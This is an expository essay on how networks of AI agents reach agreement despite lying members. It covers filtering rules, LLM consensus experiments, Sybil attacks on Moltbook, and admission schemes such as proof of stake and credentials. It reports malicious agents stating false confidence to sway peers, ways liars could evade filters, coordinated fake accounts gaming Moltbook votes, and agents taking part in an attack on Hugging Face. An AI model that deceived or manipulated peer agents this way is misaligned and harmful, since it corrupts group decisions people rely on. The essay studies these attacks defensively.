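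However, the agent also ignores honest neighbours with unusual information. If the numbers are temperatures and the neighbour that reported 100 is the only one near a fire, the rule discards the most important reading.

Filtering can also prevent honest agents from agreeing. Suppose ten honest agents form two groups of five, and each agent hears everyone in its own group and exactly one agent in the other. If one group holds 0, the other holds 100, and F = 1, every agent discards the one value it receives from the other group, so the two groups never agree.

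LeBlanc and colleagues used a property called r-robustness to rule out such networks. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents in it, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network of ten agents is only 1-robust because no agent in either group of five has more than one outside neighbour. A robustness of 2F + 1 is enough for the filter to work, because the filter removes at most 2F of an agent's neighbours, and removing k neighbours from each agent lowers robustness by at most k. The network therefore stays at least 1-robust and can't break into groups that ignore each other.

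The filter requires more of a network than agreement itself does. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites an older result that some procedure will work if n ≥ 3f + 1 and f is less than half the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the network. For the ten agents that number is five, so in theory they could tolerate two liars if they relayed messages for one another. The filter's advantage is simplicity, because an agent needs only its neighbours' latest values and the limit F.

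### Language-model agents without a procedure

Agents built on language models can choose how to combine the numbers they receive. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) found that agents with no instructions about strategy mostly averaged them, which is the method that one extreme value can distort most easily.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether such agents could reach agreement at all. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any particular result. In every round, it sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

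The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs per setting. They report 600 runs without liars, although two models, three group sizes and two sets of instructions would make 300. The table shows the results when every agent was honest.

| Runs without liars | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
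| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, no warning about liars | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warning that liars may exist | 59.1% |

Most failures were losses of liveness, in which the agents ran out of rounds before agreeing. The groups rarely settled on a wrong number. The warning made stalls more common even though there was nobody to suspect. This is discouraging for open systems, where the warning would be justified.

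Success fell further when one to four liars joined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The voting rule probably contributed, because it counted the liars' votes. With four liars, a run could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop in the same round, or if a liar voted with them.

These liars were weaker than traitorous generals because they had to send everyone the same message. The agents effectively had a shared broadcast channel, so a fixed rule would have given them agreement in one round. For example, each agent could have taken the median of all the starting numbers, or the lower of the two middle numbers in an even-sized group. With no liars, this rule would have produced valid agreement in every run.

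With liars, the honest agents would still all have chosen the same number, but that number might have come from a liar. No rule can always prevent this, because a liar that sends 23 and otherwise behaves honestly looks exactly like an honest agent that started with 23. The study's definition of success is therefore stricter than the generals' conditions. When the sender is a liar, those conditions require only that the honest generals agree.

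The results don't contradict the theorem. It guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, and these agents were improvising.

Anand and Pappas tested this explanation by adding a filter. They used 15 honest agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, and counted any common number as agreement. In theory, such a group can tolerate up to seven additional liars. In one set of ten runs per setting, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no liars, 10% with two and 30% with four. When the researchers removed the f highest and f lowest values from the list before each agent saw it, where f is the number of liars, agreement rose to 100% with both two and four liars. With six liars and no filter, the agents never agreed, even when given 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

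The filter kept working even when the number of liars exceeded the theoretical limit, because the liars did not know about the filter and aimed for very high or very low numbers, which it always removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar that stayed within the range of honest values might evade it. The theoretical limit has to cover the most damaging liar possible.

Better models may fix the failures that occur without liars. *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tests for networks of agents, includes a task in which all the agents have to agree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 out of 1, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.99, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the low rates for small Qwen models are not necessarily typical of current ones. But all the agents in these tests cooperate, and even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.58 on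 a task in which neighbours had to choose different labels.

### Whose confidence should count

When agents answer in words, the group can't discard the highest and lowest answers as it could with numbers, so it needs another way to rank them. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* used the confidence each agent stated in its own answer. It reported that a group of seven agents could withstand six malicious members on school mathematics. This method works only if malicious agents state their confidence honestly.

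*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares that method with one in which the recipient does the scoring. It points out that the earlier tests used only ten hand-picked mathematics problems. In the paper's own method, each agent answers a question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst. It then reads the remaining answers and revises its own, or keeps it if none is better. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

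Most tests had seven agents: four using a strong model, two using a weaker one and a malicious agent that gave bad answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with all seven agents connected, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when agents relied on each other's self-reported confidence. It started and ended at 69.5% when recipients did the scoring. These averages include the malicious agent, so the honest agents did better than they suggest. The four strong agents, which used GPT-5, fell from 85% to 17% with self-reports and from 83% to 82% with recipient scoring.

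By majority vote, the honest agents answered 5 of the 30 questions correctly with self-reports and 25 with recipient scoring. Thirty questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, but enough to show that it exists. The gap was narrower in larger tests with small open models. Across five full sets of commonsense questions, average accuracy fell from 46.7% to 34.7% with self-reports and rose from 46.9% to 48.9% with recipient scoring.

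Self-reports helped the weaker agents more than recipient scoring did. On 100 mathematics problems, self-reports raised these agents' accuracy from 23% to 49%, while recipient scoring raised it from 26% to 34%. But self-reports also lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%, while recipient scoring lowered it only from 81% to 78%.

A more capable model did not make self-reports safe. Lee and colleagues gave student mathematics competition problems to a group of three malicious agents and four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. Working alone, the four solved every problem. After the exchange, their accuracy was 10% with self-reports and 93% with recipient scoring. Self-reports made them defer to whoever claimed to be most certain, even though they had already solved the problems.

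Three liars among seven is more than the generals could tolerate. The agents could do better because, as with school arithmetic, they could check the answers themselves. Recipient scoring would help much less with facts the recipient can't check, such as a warehouse's stock. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They tested only one kind of attack, in groups of seven and nine.

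### Do the guarantees apply to agents that act by chance?

The classical theory describes participants that follow a fixed procedure, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Berdoz and colleagues call it unclear how the classical guarantees carry over to such agents. A stronger objection is that the guarantees don't apply to them.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses classical methods to coordinate language-model agents. Some agents answer a question and others score the answers. The scorers broadcast their scores in signed messages and combine them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. Jo and Park assume a known maximum message delay and an honest majority. In one example with eight honest scorers, the system chose a correct answer until the number of dishonest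 scorers reached seven, as the theory predicts.

The theory doesn't depend on how a participant forms its opinion, so the strong form of the objection is wrong. Lamport and colleagues take each general's opinion as given and guarantee only what happens to it afterwards. A language model can therefore supply the opinion, however erratic, while ordinary software sends the messages, checks the signatures and counts the votes. If the model also has to carry out the procedure, it may make mistakes, and an agent that makes them counts as a liar. Anand and Pappas similarly attribute their own results to the difference between an agent's improvised behaviour and a sound rule.

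Weaker forms of the objection are more convincing. One concerns what counts as agreement. The generals' procedure counts identical orders, but two language models rarely word a plan identically. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can also reason differently from its peers without being faulty or selfish. A group can get around this by voting on one agent's exact text or on a fixed list of options, but whoever writes the text or list gains extra influence.

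Honest mistakes also count toward the number of liars a group can tolerate. A group of four can tolerate one liar. If it already contains one, a serious mistake by any of the other three can break the guarantee. The table shows how often this would happen if each honest agent made such a mistake in 5% of decisions, independently of the others.

| Group size | Liars and mistaken agents it can tolerate | Chance of exceeding the limit with one liar present |
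|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 14.3% |
| 7 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.8% |

Larger groups help only if the mistakes are independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore distinguishes errors that are spread over many wrong answers from errors that concentrate on one. If six of seven honest agents share a misconception, they can outvote the seventh without any liar in the group. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that this danger is realistic, and no agreement procedure can remove it.

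Lying is also more effective when honest participants disagree. In Jo and Park's example, eight honest scorers rated the same correct answer anywhere from 19 to 100 out of 100, and its combined score was lower than a wrong answer's. The geometric median limits how far dishonest scores can move the result, but it protects less well when the honest scores are far apart.

Finally, participants can agree on a bad decision. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deleting a company's active backups. A classical system would carry out the command on every computer because they all agree on what the command is, and this would still count as safe in the technical sense.

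### A known membership and a known limit

All of these guarantees require a list of members and a limit on how many of them may be lying. Pease and colleagues fix the number of members and the limit in advance, and assume that each recipient can identify the sender. LeBlanc and colleagues' filter needs only a local limit, F, but someone still has to choose it. Jo and Park assume that most members of each group are honest. In every experiment, the researchers decided who took part.

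Overestimating the number of liars may do little harm. When Anand and Pappas set their filter for six liars, the agents agreed in all ten runs whether there were actually none, two or four. Underestimating is more dangerous because false values can get through the filter. If the agent holding 12 hears 10, 13 and two false values of 100, a filter set for one liar leaves 12, 13 and 100, which average about 41.7.

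In an open system, it isn't clear how anyone would know how many participants there are or how many of them might lie. Members arrive and leave, so any list soon goes out of date. Signatures can prove that a message came from a particular member, but Gil, Yemini and colleagues stress in *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) that confirming an agent's identity does not show that it is trustworthy. Some procedures work even when nobody knows how many participants are present, but they still need a limit on the proportion of liars. One party can exceed that limit if it can join under many names. For example, 100 honest agents can tolerate at most 49 liars, so 50 false identities would be too many.

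## Free identities and the Sybil attack

Agreement procedures count identities, the names under which participants appear, so they work only if different names belong to different parties. Without signatures, for example, the total number of members must be more than three times the number of liars. Nine honest agents can therefore withstand four liars, but not five. An attacker who needs a real accomplice for each liar may struggle to recruit the fifth. If an identity is only a name and a digital key, the attacker can generate the fifth on any computer in a moment.

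The honest side can't easily outgrow such an attacker, because each extra false identity takes two more real, honest members to offset. Signatures don't help either, since they can't show that two keys have different owners.

In a Sybil attack, one party presents itself as many independent participants. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can realistically meet. He assumed a setting that favors the defenders, where every message reaches everyone within a known time, nobody can block messages, and encryption works. An attack that succeeds there should also succeed on a real network.

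An agent has three ways to learn whether two identities belong to different parties. It can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or accept the word of other participants. Douceur worked out what the last two methods can achieve without a trusted authority.

### Testing newcomers directly

Two identities can prove directly that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. An agent might therefore send each newcomer a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer about a minute of trial and error but almost no time to check, and reject any answer that arrives late. Or it could ask each newcomer to store a large amount of random data and later repeat parts of it.

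These tests fail when participants have unequal resources. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with five times that member's computing power can solve five puzzles in the time allowed and gain five identities, enough to defeat the nine honest agents. Differences this large are common, since some people run agents on a laptop and others rent a data centre's computers by the hour.

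Douceur also estimates that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of its identities being faulty, and each faulty party can present g identities, the system can tolerate only φ/g of its parties being faulty. With φ at one third and g at five, that is one party in 15. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because false identities also increase the total number of identities. An exact count gives about one party in 11.

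The tests also have to take place at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. Newcomers to an open system arrive at all hours, so to be safe, the group would have to retest all its members together whenever it admitted someone.

Storage tests partly avoid this problem. An agent can keep asking for new excerpts, and an attacker who has deleted one identity's data to make room for another's will eventually fail one of these requests. But the test works only if the data fills most of a member's storage, so honest members would have little space left for anything else. Douceur suggests making the stored data useful, for example by having members hold encrypted files that someone needs.

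### Accepting other participants' word

No agent in a large system has time to test everyone, so it might accept any newcomer that enough existing members vouch for. If three vouchers are enough, three liars who have passed the tests can vouch for a fake fourth identity, then a fifth, and so on. A single attacker with enough computing power to pass three tests at once can do the same. The required number of vouchers therefore has to exceed the number of liars, which nobody in an open system knows. Requiring a very high number would also exclude honest newcomers with few contacts.

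An attacker can sometimes get several identities accepted even when every member who vouches for them is honest. For example, a system might have 100 honest members who each test newcomers at a time of their own choosing, and a rule that ten members must vouch for each newcomer. An attacker with one ordinary computer can present one name to the first ten members and pass their tests, then present a second name to the next ten, and continue until it has ten names, each sincerely vouched for by ten honest members.

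To prevent this, all 100 members would have to test newcomers at once. Douceur shows that an honest newcomer could handle the 100 puzzles by combining them into one whose solution answers them all. An attacker could try the same for several false identities, but a challenger would notice that their solutions matched. Storage tests probably can't be combined, because space that holds one challenger's data can't also hold another's.

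Admitting participants safely without an authority thus requires nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests by everyone and more vouchers than there are faulty parties. Douceur proves what goes wrong when these conditions fail. His claim that large systems can't meet them is convincing, but it is a judgement about practice. A dozen laboratories with identical computers might meet all three conditions, but they could also confirm each other's identities by telephone.

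Some systems that appear to have no central authority implicitly depend on one. Douceur gives the example of a file-storage system that identified each computer partly by its internet address. Attackers could not invent addresses freely because an outside organisation, ICANN, controlled how they were allocated. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would remove much of this protection, even though the feature's designers had no connection with the storage system.

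### Whitewashing and the distrust of newcomers

An attacker can also use false identities one after another, dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. This is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banned her, she moved to another group.

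In a second case, the deception damaged the group itself. A girl posed as a parent in a group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, many members stopped posting, and the group began asking people to prove that they were parents, which put off some honest newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick built a mathematical model to find out whether a community could avoid this kind of suspicion. In each round, the members meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the members. Everyone can see the full record of every identity, but anyone can switch to a new identity for free.

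With permanent identities, members can sustain cooperation simply by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. If identities are free, a member can cheat, collect the payoff of 2, then change names and be welcomed as a newcomer.

The community could trust newcomers by default and distrust them only after a round in which somebody cheated. In theory, this threat deters all cheating, but people press the wrong key or lose their connection, and a few enjoy causing trouble. If each of 1,000 members makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, only about one round in 23,000 would be free of mistakes, so the community would distrust newcomers almost all the time.

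Imposing dues on newcomers does work. Newcomers cooperate with established members, who may cheat them only in rounds chosen by a public random draw. In those rounds, a newcomer's payoff is 2 lower than an established member's if the partner is established. It is 1 lower if the partner is also new, because an established member could have exploited that partner. If a tenth of the members leave each round, imposing dues in about 58% of rounds is just enough to cancel the 1 that a member would gain by cheating and starting again under a new identity.

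Real communities collect dues from newcomers in less obvious ways. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately. New sellers might have to accept lower prices.

Dues lower the average gain per round from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

The community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced when α is 0.1 and about 11% when α is 0.2, so distrust does more harm where turnover is high. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. To deter cheats, a community has to treat established members better than new ones. But it can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so it can't penalise one without penalising the other.

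The proof assumes an accurate public record of who cheated whom. False identities can corrupt that record by praising one another, so losses in a real system could well be larger.

### How long a probation has to last

A simplified calculation shows how much honest newcomers may have to pay. Suppose good standing is worth 1 a round, and that an agent values each later round at 0.9 times the one before it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each round has the same effect. An agent can cheat once for a gain of 2. Everyone finds out immediately, so it returns in the next round under a new name and earns nothing during a probation of k rounds. The probation costs the cheat

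0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ.

| Rounds of probation | Cost to a returning cheat | Deters a gain of 2? | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | No | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | No | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.44 | Yes | 2.71 |
| 10 | 5.86 | Yes | 6.51 |
| Endless | 9.00 | Yes | 10.00 |

Three rounds of probation are enough, but an honest newcomer loses 2.71 of the 10 that immediate good standing is worth. The honest newcomer loses slightly more than the cheat, whose probation starts a round later. Dues are less wasteful than this kind of probation because established members receive part of what the newcomer loses.

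In this example, a cheat loses at most 9 from any probation, so probation cannot deter a fraud worth 10. The sales agent that fills 200 small orders and then keeps the payment for a very large one might accept any probation the marketplace imposed.

The calculation also assumes that the cheat uses one identity at a time, as Friedman and Resnick's players do. If identities are free, a cheat can create several and let the spares serve their three-round probation while the first one does business. When the first is exposed, the cheat switches to a spare in good standing and loses nothing. A waiting period therefore deters this kind of cheat only if the cheat has to spend something scarce, such as money or work, on each identity during that period.

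### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community or market. It need not reveal the person's name. Members could still use ordinary identities, but others would refuse to cooperate with anyone who did. Someone who uses the single-issue identifier is in effect promising not to come back as somebody else, so the community can trust newcomers from the start.

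An intermediary has to issue these identifiers, and Friedman and Resnick describe how it can do so without learning which identifier belongs to whom. The method is called a blind signature, and they illustrate it with a paper version. A woman writes her chosen identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She then takes out the letter and shows it to other members to prove that her identifier is valid. Encryption software can carry out the same steps in moments.

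The protection is imperfect. If a new identifier appears just after the woman applies, the intermediary can guess that it is hers, so she should wait a random time before using it. Someone can also obtain extra identifiers by borrowing other people's real identities, although most people would presumably be reluctant to lend theirs.

Deciding how widely each identifier should apply is also difficult. If one identifier covers all online auctions, a dishonest seller can't escape a bad record by moving to another site. But it also links activities that people may want to keep separate. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

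Their solution doesn't contradict Douceur's argument, because the intermediary is a central authority that knows who the applicants are. For software agents, the intermediary would have to issue identifiers to the agents' principals, since anyone can copy a program. Entry fees and other ways of making identities harder to obtain or more accountable don't all require knowing who the applicants are, but they have other drawbacks.

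### Counting the participants on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within days of its launch in January 2026. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, these agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Wiz's researchers had discovered that outsiders could read the site's database, and they compared the number of registered agents with the number of owner records. They also found that the site didn't limit how quickly someone could register agents and couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human using a script.

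Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners is weak evidence for this, partly because a Wiz researcher may have inflated it. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his agent register a million users. An earlier report, Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, put the number at 500,000. If these accounts were part of the 1.5 million, everyone else averaged about 29 agents per owner if he registered a million, or 59 if he registered 500,000.

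Nagli's test is better evidence of the danger than the ratio is. He said he could register a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). If a million of the 1.5 million accounts were his, one person held two thirds of the site's identities, twice the share at which agreement without signatures becomes impossible.

Dividing agents by owners is also questionable because, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes, linking an agent to a human was optional, so some agents may have had no owner record. One person can also open several accounts and so have several owner records. The true number of people could therefore be higher or lower than 17,000.

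*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents, roughly 12%, had ever posted or commented. Spread over 17,000 owners, that would be about 11 active agents each.

Even with an accurate ratio, researchers could not tell whether anyone had carried out a Sybil attack, because a person may reasonably have separate agents for email, shopping and programming. Running several agents becomes an attack when they pose as independent participants and their number matters, for example in a vote. To detect an attack, researchers have to look at what the agents do.

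*Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched 27,270 Moltbook agents for four signs of common control: identical posts under different names, activity at the same times, names that differ only by a number, and replies to the agent's own posts. It found at least one sign in 3,734 agents (13.7%), but three or more in only 20. The true share under common control could be lower than 13.7%, because plenty of honest users reply to their own posts, and 1,183 of the agents did so. It could also be higher, because a careful attacker would vary the names, wording and timing.

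In at least one case, the people responsible described their intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a team of researchers created multiple Moltbook accounts and coordinated their votes to make their posts more visible. Moltbook allowed only one agent per human, but the team found this rule trivial to get around. Hundreds of agents belonging to other people then followed the posts to outside material.

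Registrations are a poor guide to participation outside Moltbook too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. By 13 May 2026, three blockchains held about 173,000 registrations, including some that users had made in batches. The share with a valid registration file was 83.3% on BSC, 29.3% on Ethereum and 26.9% on Base. These shares do not measure how many identities are false, because a genuine agent may lack a file and one owner may have several agents with valid files.

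Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes a Meta executive describing the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Linking agents to owners would make it easier to spot one person's 88 agents if the link is compulsory and opening 88 owner accounts is much harder than registering 88 agents. Wiz found that Moltbook's owner records contained email addresses and social-media names, and Friedman and Resnick pointed out in 2001 that anyone could get a new email address for free.

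## Rules of admission

To stop one party from joining many times, a system has to require something from each newcomer that no party can supply that many times. It might require computing power, money, proof of who is behind the agent, links to existing members, or a deposit. It might also inspect the agent itself, which does little to prevent duplicates but may keep out harmful agents. Every rule wrongly admits some participants and wrongly refuses others, and each requires members to trust someone or something.

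### Paying with computing power or money

Douceur's puzzles failed as a test of identity because an attacker with five times the computing power could pass as five participants. Blockchains avoid this problem by counting computing power instead of participants. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described the principle as one vote per processor. In this method, called proof of work, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared ledger and collects a reward. A miner with 10% of the total computing power wins about 10% of the races, however many names it uses.

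When two versions of the ledger conflict, members accept the one that took more work to produce. An attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together can therefore rewrite recent history. The attacker usually profits by sending coins to an exchange, swapping them for another currency, withdrawing the proceeds, and then releasing a longer version of the ledger that omits the payment.

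Attackers repeatedly gained a majority of the computing power on Ethereum Classic, a small blockchain that separated from Ethereum in 2016. In January 2019, the exchange Coinbase reported that attackers had reversed payments worth about $1.1 million. Three more attacks followed within about a month in mid-2020. According to the analysis firm Bitquery, the attacker in the first of these rented computing power for about half a day, paying about $192,000, and reversed payments worth $5.6 million. Ethereum Classic used the same kind of puzzle as the far larger Ethereum, so attackers could rent plenty of suitable machines from owners who had no interest in Ethereum Classic's survival.

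The economist Eric Budish had argued in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) that this weakness is built into proof of work. Miners keep joining as long as mining is profitable, so their combined spending per block settles at about the reward, p. An attacker has to outspend them for long enough to overtake the honest version of the ledger. This costs about kp, where k is the number of blocks' worth of mining the attacker pays for, after subtracting the rewards it earns. If a successful attack is worth V, the system deters it only if

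p > V / k.

If k is 100 and an attack would yield $5 million, the reward has to exceed $50,000 per block, or about $2.6 billion a year at Bitcoin's pace of one block every ten minutes. Deterring a theft ten times as large would cost ten times as much. Most security is cheaper than this. For example, a slightly longer encryption key makes a code vastly harder to break at almost no extra cost.

Budish allows one exception. If mining machines are useless for anything else, and an attack would destroy the currency's value, the attacker also loses the value of its machines. The risk of this loss may protect Bitcoin, whose miners use specialised chips, but it did not protect Ethereum Classic.

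Proof of stake replaces computing power with money. Members lock up some of the system's own currency, and their influence is proportional to the amount. Ethereum has worked this way since 2022. Its members can be made to accept two contradictory histories as final only if holders of at least a third of the locked money sign both. The two signatures prove misconduct, which lets the system destroy those holders' money. If members had locked up $60 billion, the attack would cost at least $20 billion, and the attackers could not reduce that cost by renting the money briefly and returning it. In later work with Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden, Budish accepted that a system with such penalties can avoid his earlier limit, but only if messages arrive within a known time.

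Neither method formally excludes anyone. In practice, someone with only a laptop or modest savings has almost no influence, and small holders join pools that act for them. The two largest Bitcoin mining pools have at times together controlled more than half of the network's computing power, so its members may be trusting two companies without realizing it.

Giving members influence in proportion to their wealth works better for maintaining a shared ledger than for voting on whether a seller is honest, where one rich liar could outvote a hundred truthful customers. Wealth also doesn't measure the quality of a member's contributions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, recommend blockchains as a shared record of identities, permissions and payments between strangers' agents, but warn that a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning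 is correct or its information true. For example, if a warehouse's agent records a false stock figure, the blockchain will store it unchanged.

### Credentials that name a principal

A credential links an agent to a principal who can be held responsible for it. An issuer checks the principal's identity, then signs a statement that whoever holds a certain digital key acts for that principal. Other agents check the issuer's signature and ask the newcomer to prove that it holds the key. A marketplace that requires such credentials can see that 88 agents belong to one person, count them as one, and stop that person from returning under a new name. Dishonest principals can still get in, but their victims know whom to sue.

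Most of the technical parts exist. Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that two of them, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, are mature standards. A decentralised identifier lets an agent prove that a name is its own without a central register, and a recipient can check a verifiable credential without contacting its issuer. However, they found no issuer trusted widely enough to make such credentials meaningful. The closest parallel they give is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A free, automated service called Let's Encrypt solved the equivalent problem there by vouching for websites' encryption keys. Nobody has the standing or the funding to do this for agents. A company that runs an agent platform can vouch for the agents on it but has no reason to vouch for anyone else's, and an agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no issuer at all.

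Some closed networks do have trusted issuers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which opened in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Mastercard could do this because everyone involved had already agreed to its rules.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential that should no longer be trusted, is also unsolved. According to Reid and colleagues, there is no reliable way to announce that a credential has been revoked without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If credentials last 24 hours, an agent hijacked at a random moment keeps a valid one for another 12 hours on average, which is ample time for fraud. Shortening the lifetime to an hour means 10,000 agents need 240,000 renewals a day, and all of them stop working if the issuer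 is offline for long. Reid and colleagues add that frequent reissue does not suit agents that run for months.

Later developments have not closed either gap. On 27 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST acknowledges that present standards do not fully meet every principle. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature by the time his group begins this kind of work (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

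Marie Eichholtzer, a World Bank specialist, made a similar assessment of governments in November. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that she rated existing systems strong at confirming who approved an action, partial at showing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means of confirming that a specific action is within an agent's authority were still "to be built". The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, started a group on the subject in July with the backing of 54 governments, but the group can only prepare material for other bodies to turn into standards.

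Engineers have not settled what the credential should identify. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how existing standards had blurred the difference between a program and one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent starts a second agent to do part of a job, because a service may need to know which copy is making the request and who authorised it.

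Some businesses exclude agents. United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, after unintended purchases and misuse of customers' accounts. Delta lets agents book through a customer's account but holds the customer responsible. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports both decisions from a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells identity credentials and so has an interest in presenting them as the solution. The company's objection to a ban is still fair, because a ban turns away honest customers' agents along with hijacked ones.

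Credentials can harm privacy the most. If an agent shows the same key everywhere, any two sites can compare records and link its owner's activities. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests may reveal far more than browsing does. For example, they may show that its owner wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their current employer. She argues that a service often needs proof of authority rather than a name. If the service looks each agent up in a central list, whoever runs the list sees every visit. Blind signatures, which Friedman and Resnick suggested for people, would prevent some of this tracking, but an agent that nobody can trace is harder to hold to account.

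Proof of personhood is a weaker requirement, which shows that a distinct human being is behind an agent, ideally without revealing which one. Reid and colleagues suggest issuing each person at most one root credential, from which all of that person's agents would derive their own. Such checks usually rely on state documents, telephone numbers or bank cards, and Reid and colleagues note that they are hard to scale up. The checks also exclude people who lack the documents, a group that the World Bank has put at around 850 million. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans irises to make sure that nobody enrols twice, but in 2024 data-protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans. No check prevents someone from enrolling honestly and then selling the credential.

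Knowing who an agent's principal is also does not guarantee that the agent will behave well. William Zhang of the World Bank argues that checking identities at admission does not prevent damage afterwards. He cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents, all with the same easily identifiable principal, took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test.

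### Vouching through a social graph

Trust between members can partly replace an issuer. Two members are linked if they know and trust each other outside the system, and these links form a social graph. An attacker can create a million false members and link them to one another as densely as it likes, but links to honest members are scarce because each one requires a real person's trust.

Haifeng Yu and colleagues used this scarcity in *SybilGuard* (2006). Each member permanently pairs its links at random, so a route arriving by one link always leaves by the same other link. Every member sends out a route of w steps, and an established member accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross. In a network of a million members, w is about 2,000, and two random routes of that length have a roughly 98% chance of meeting if the network is well connected.

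For each of its links, a member keeps a list of whose routes have arrived through that link, with one place for each distance from 1 to w. Every route from the false region must enter through a link between a false member and an honest one, and the honest member's list for that link has only w places. An attacker with g such links can therefore get at most about gw false identities accepted, regardless of how many it has created. With w at about 2,000, ten links would admit up to about 20,000 false identities.

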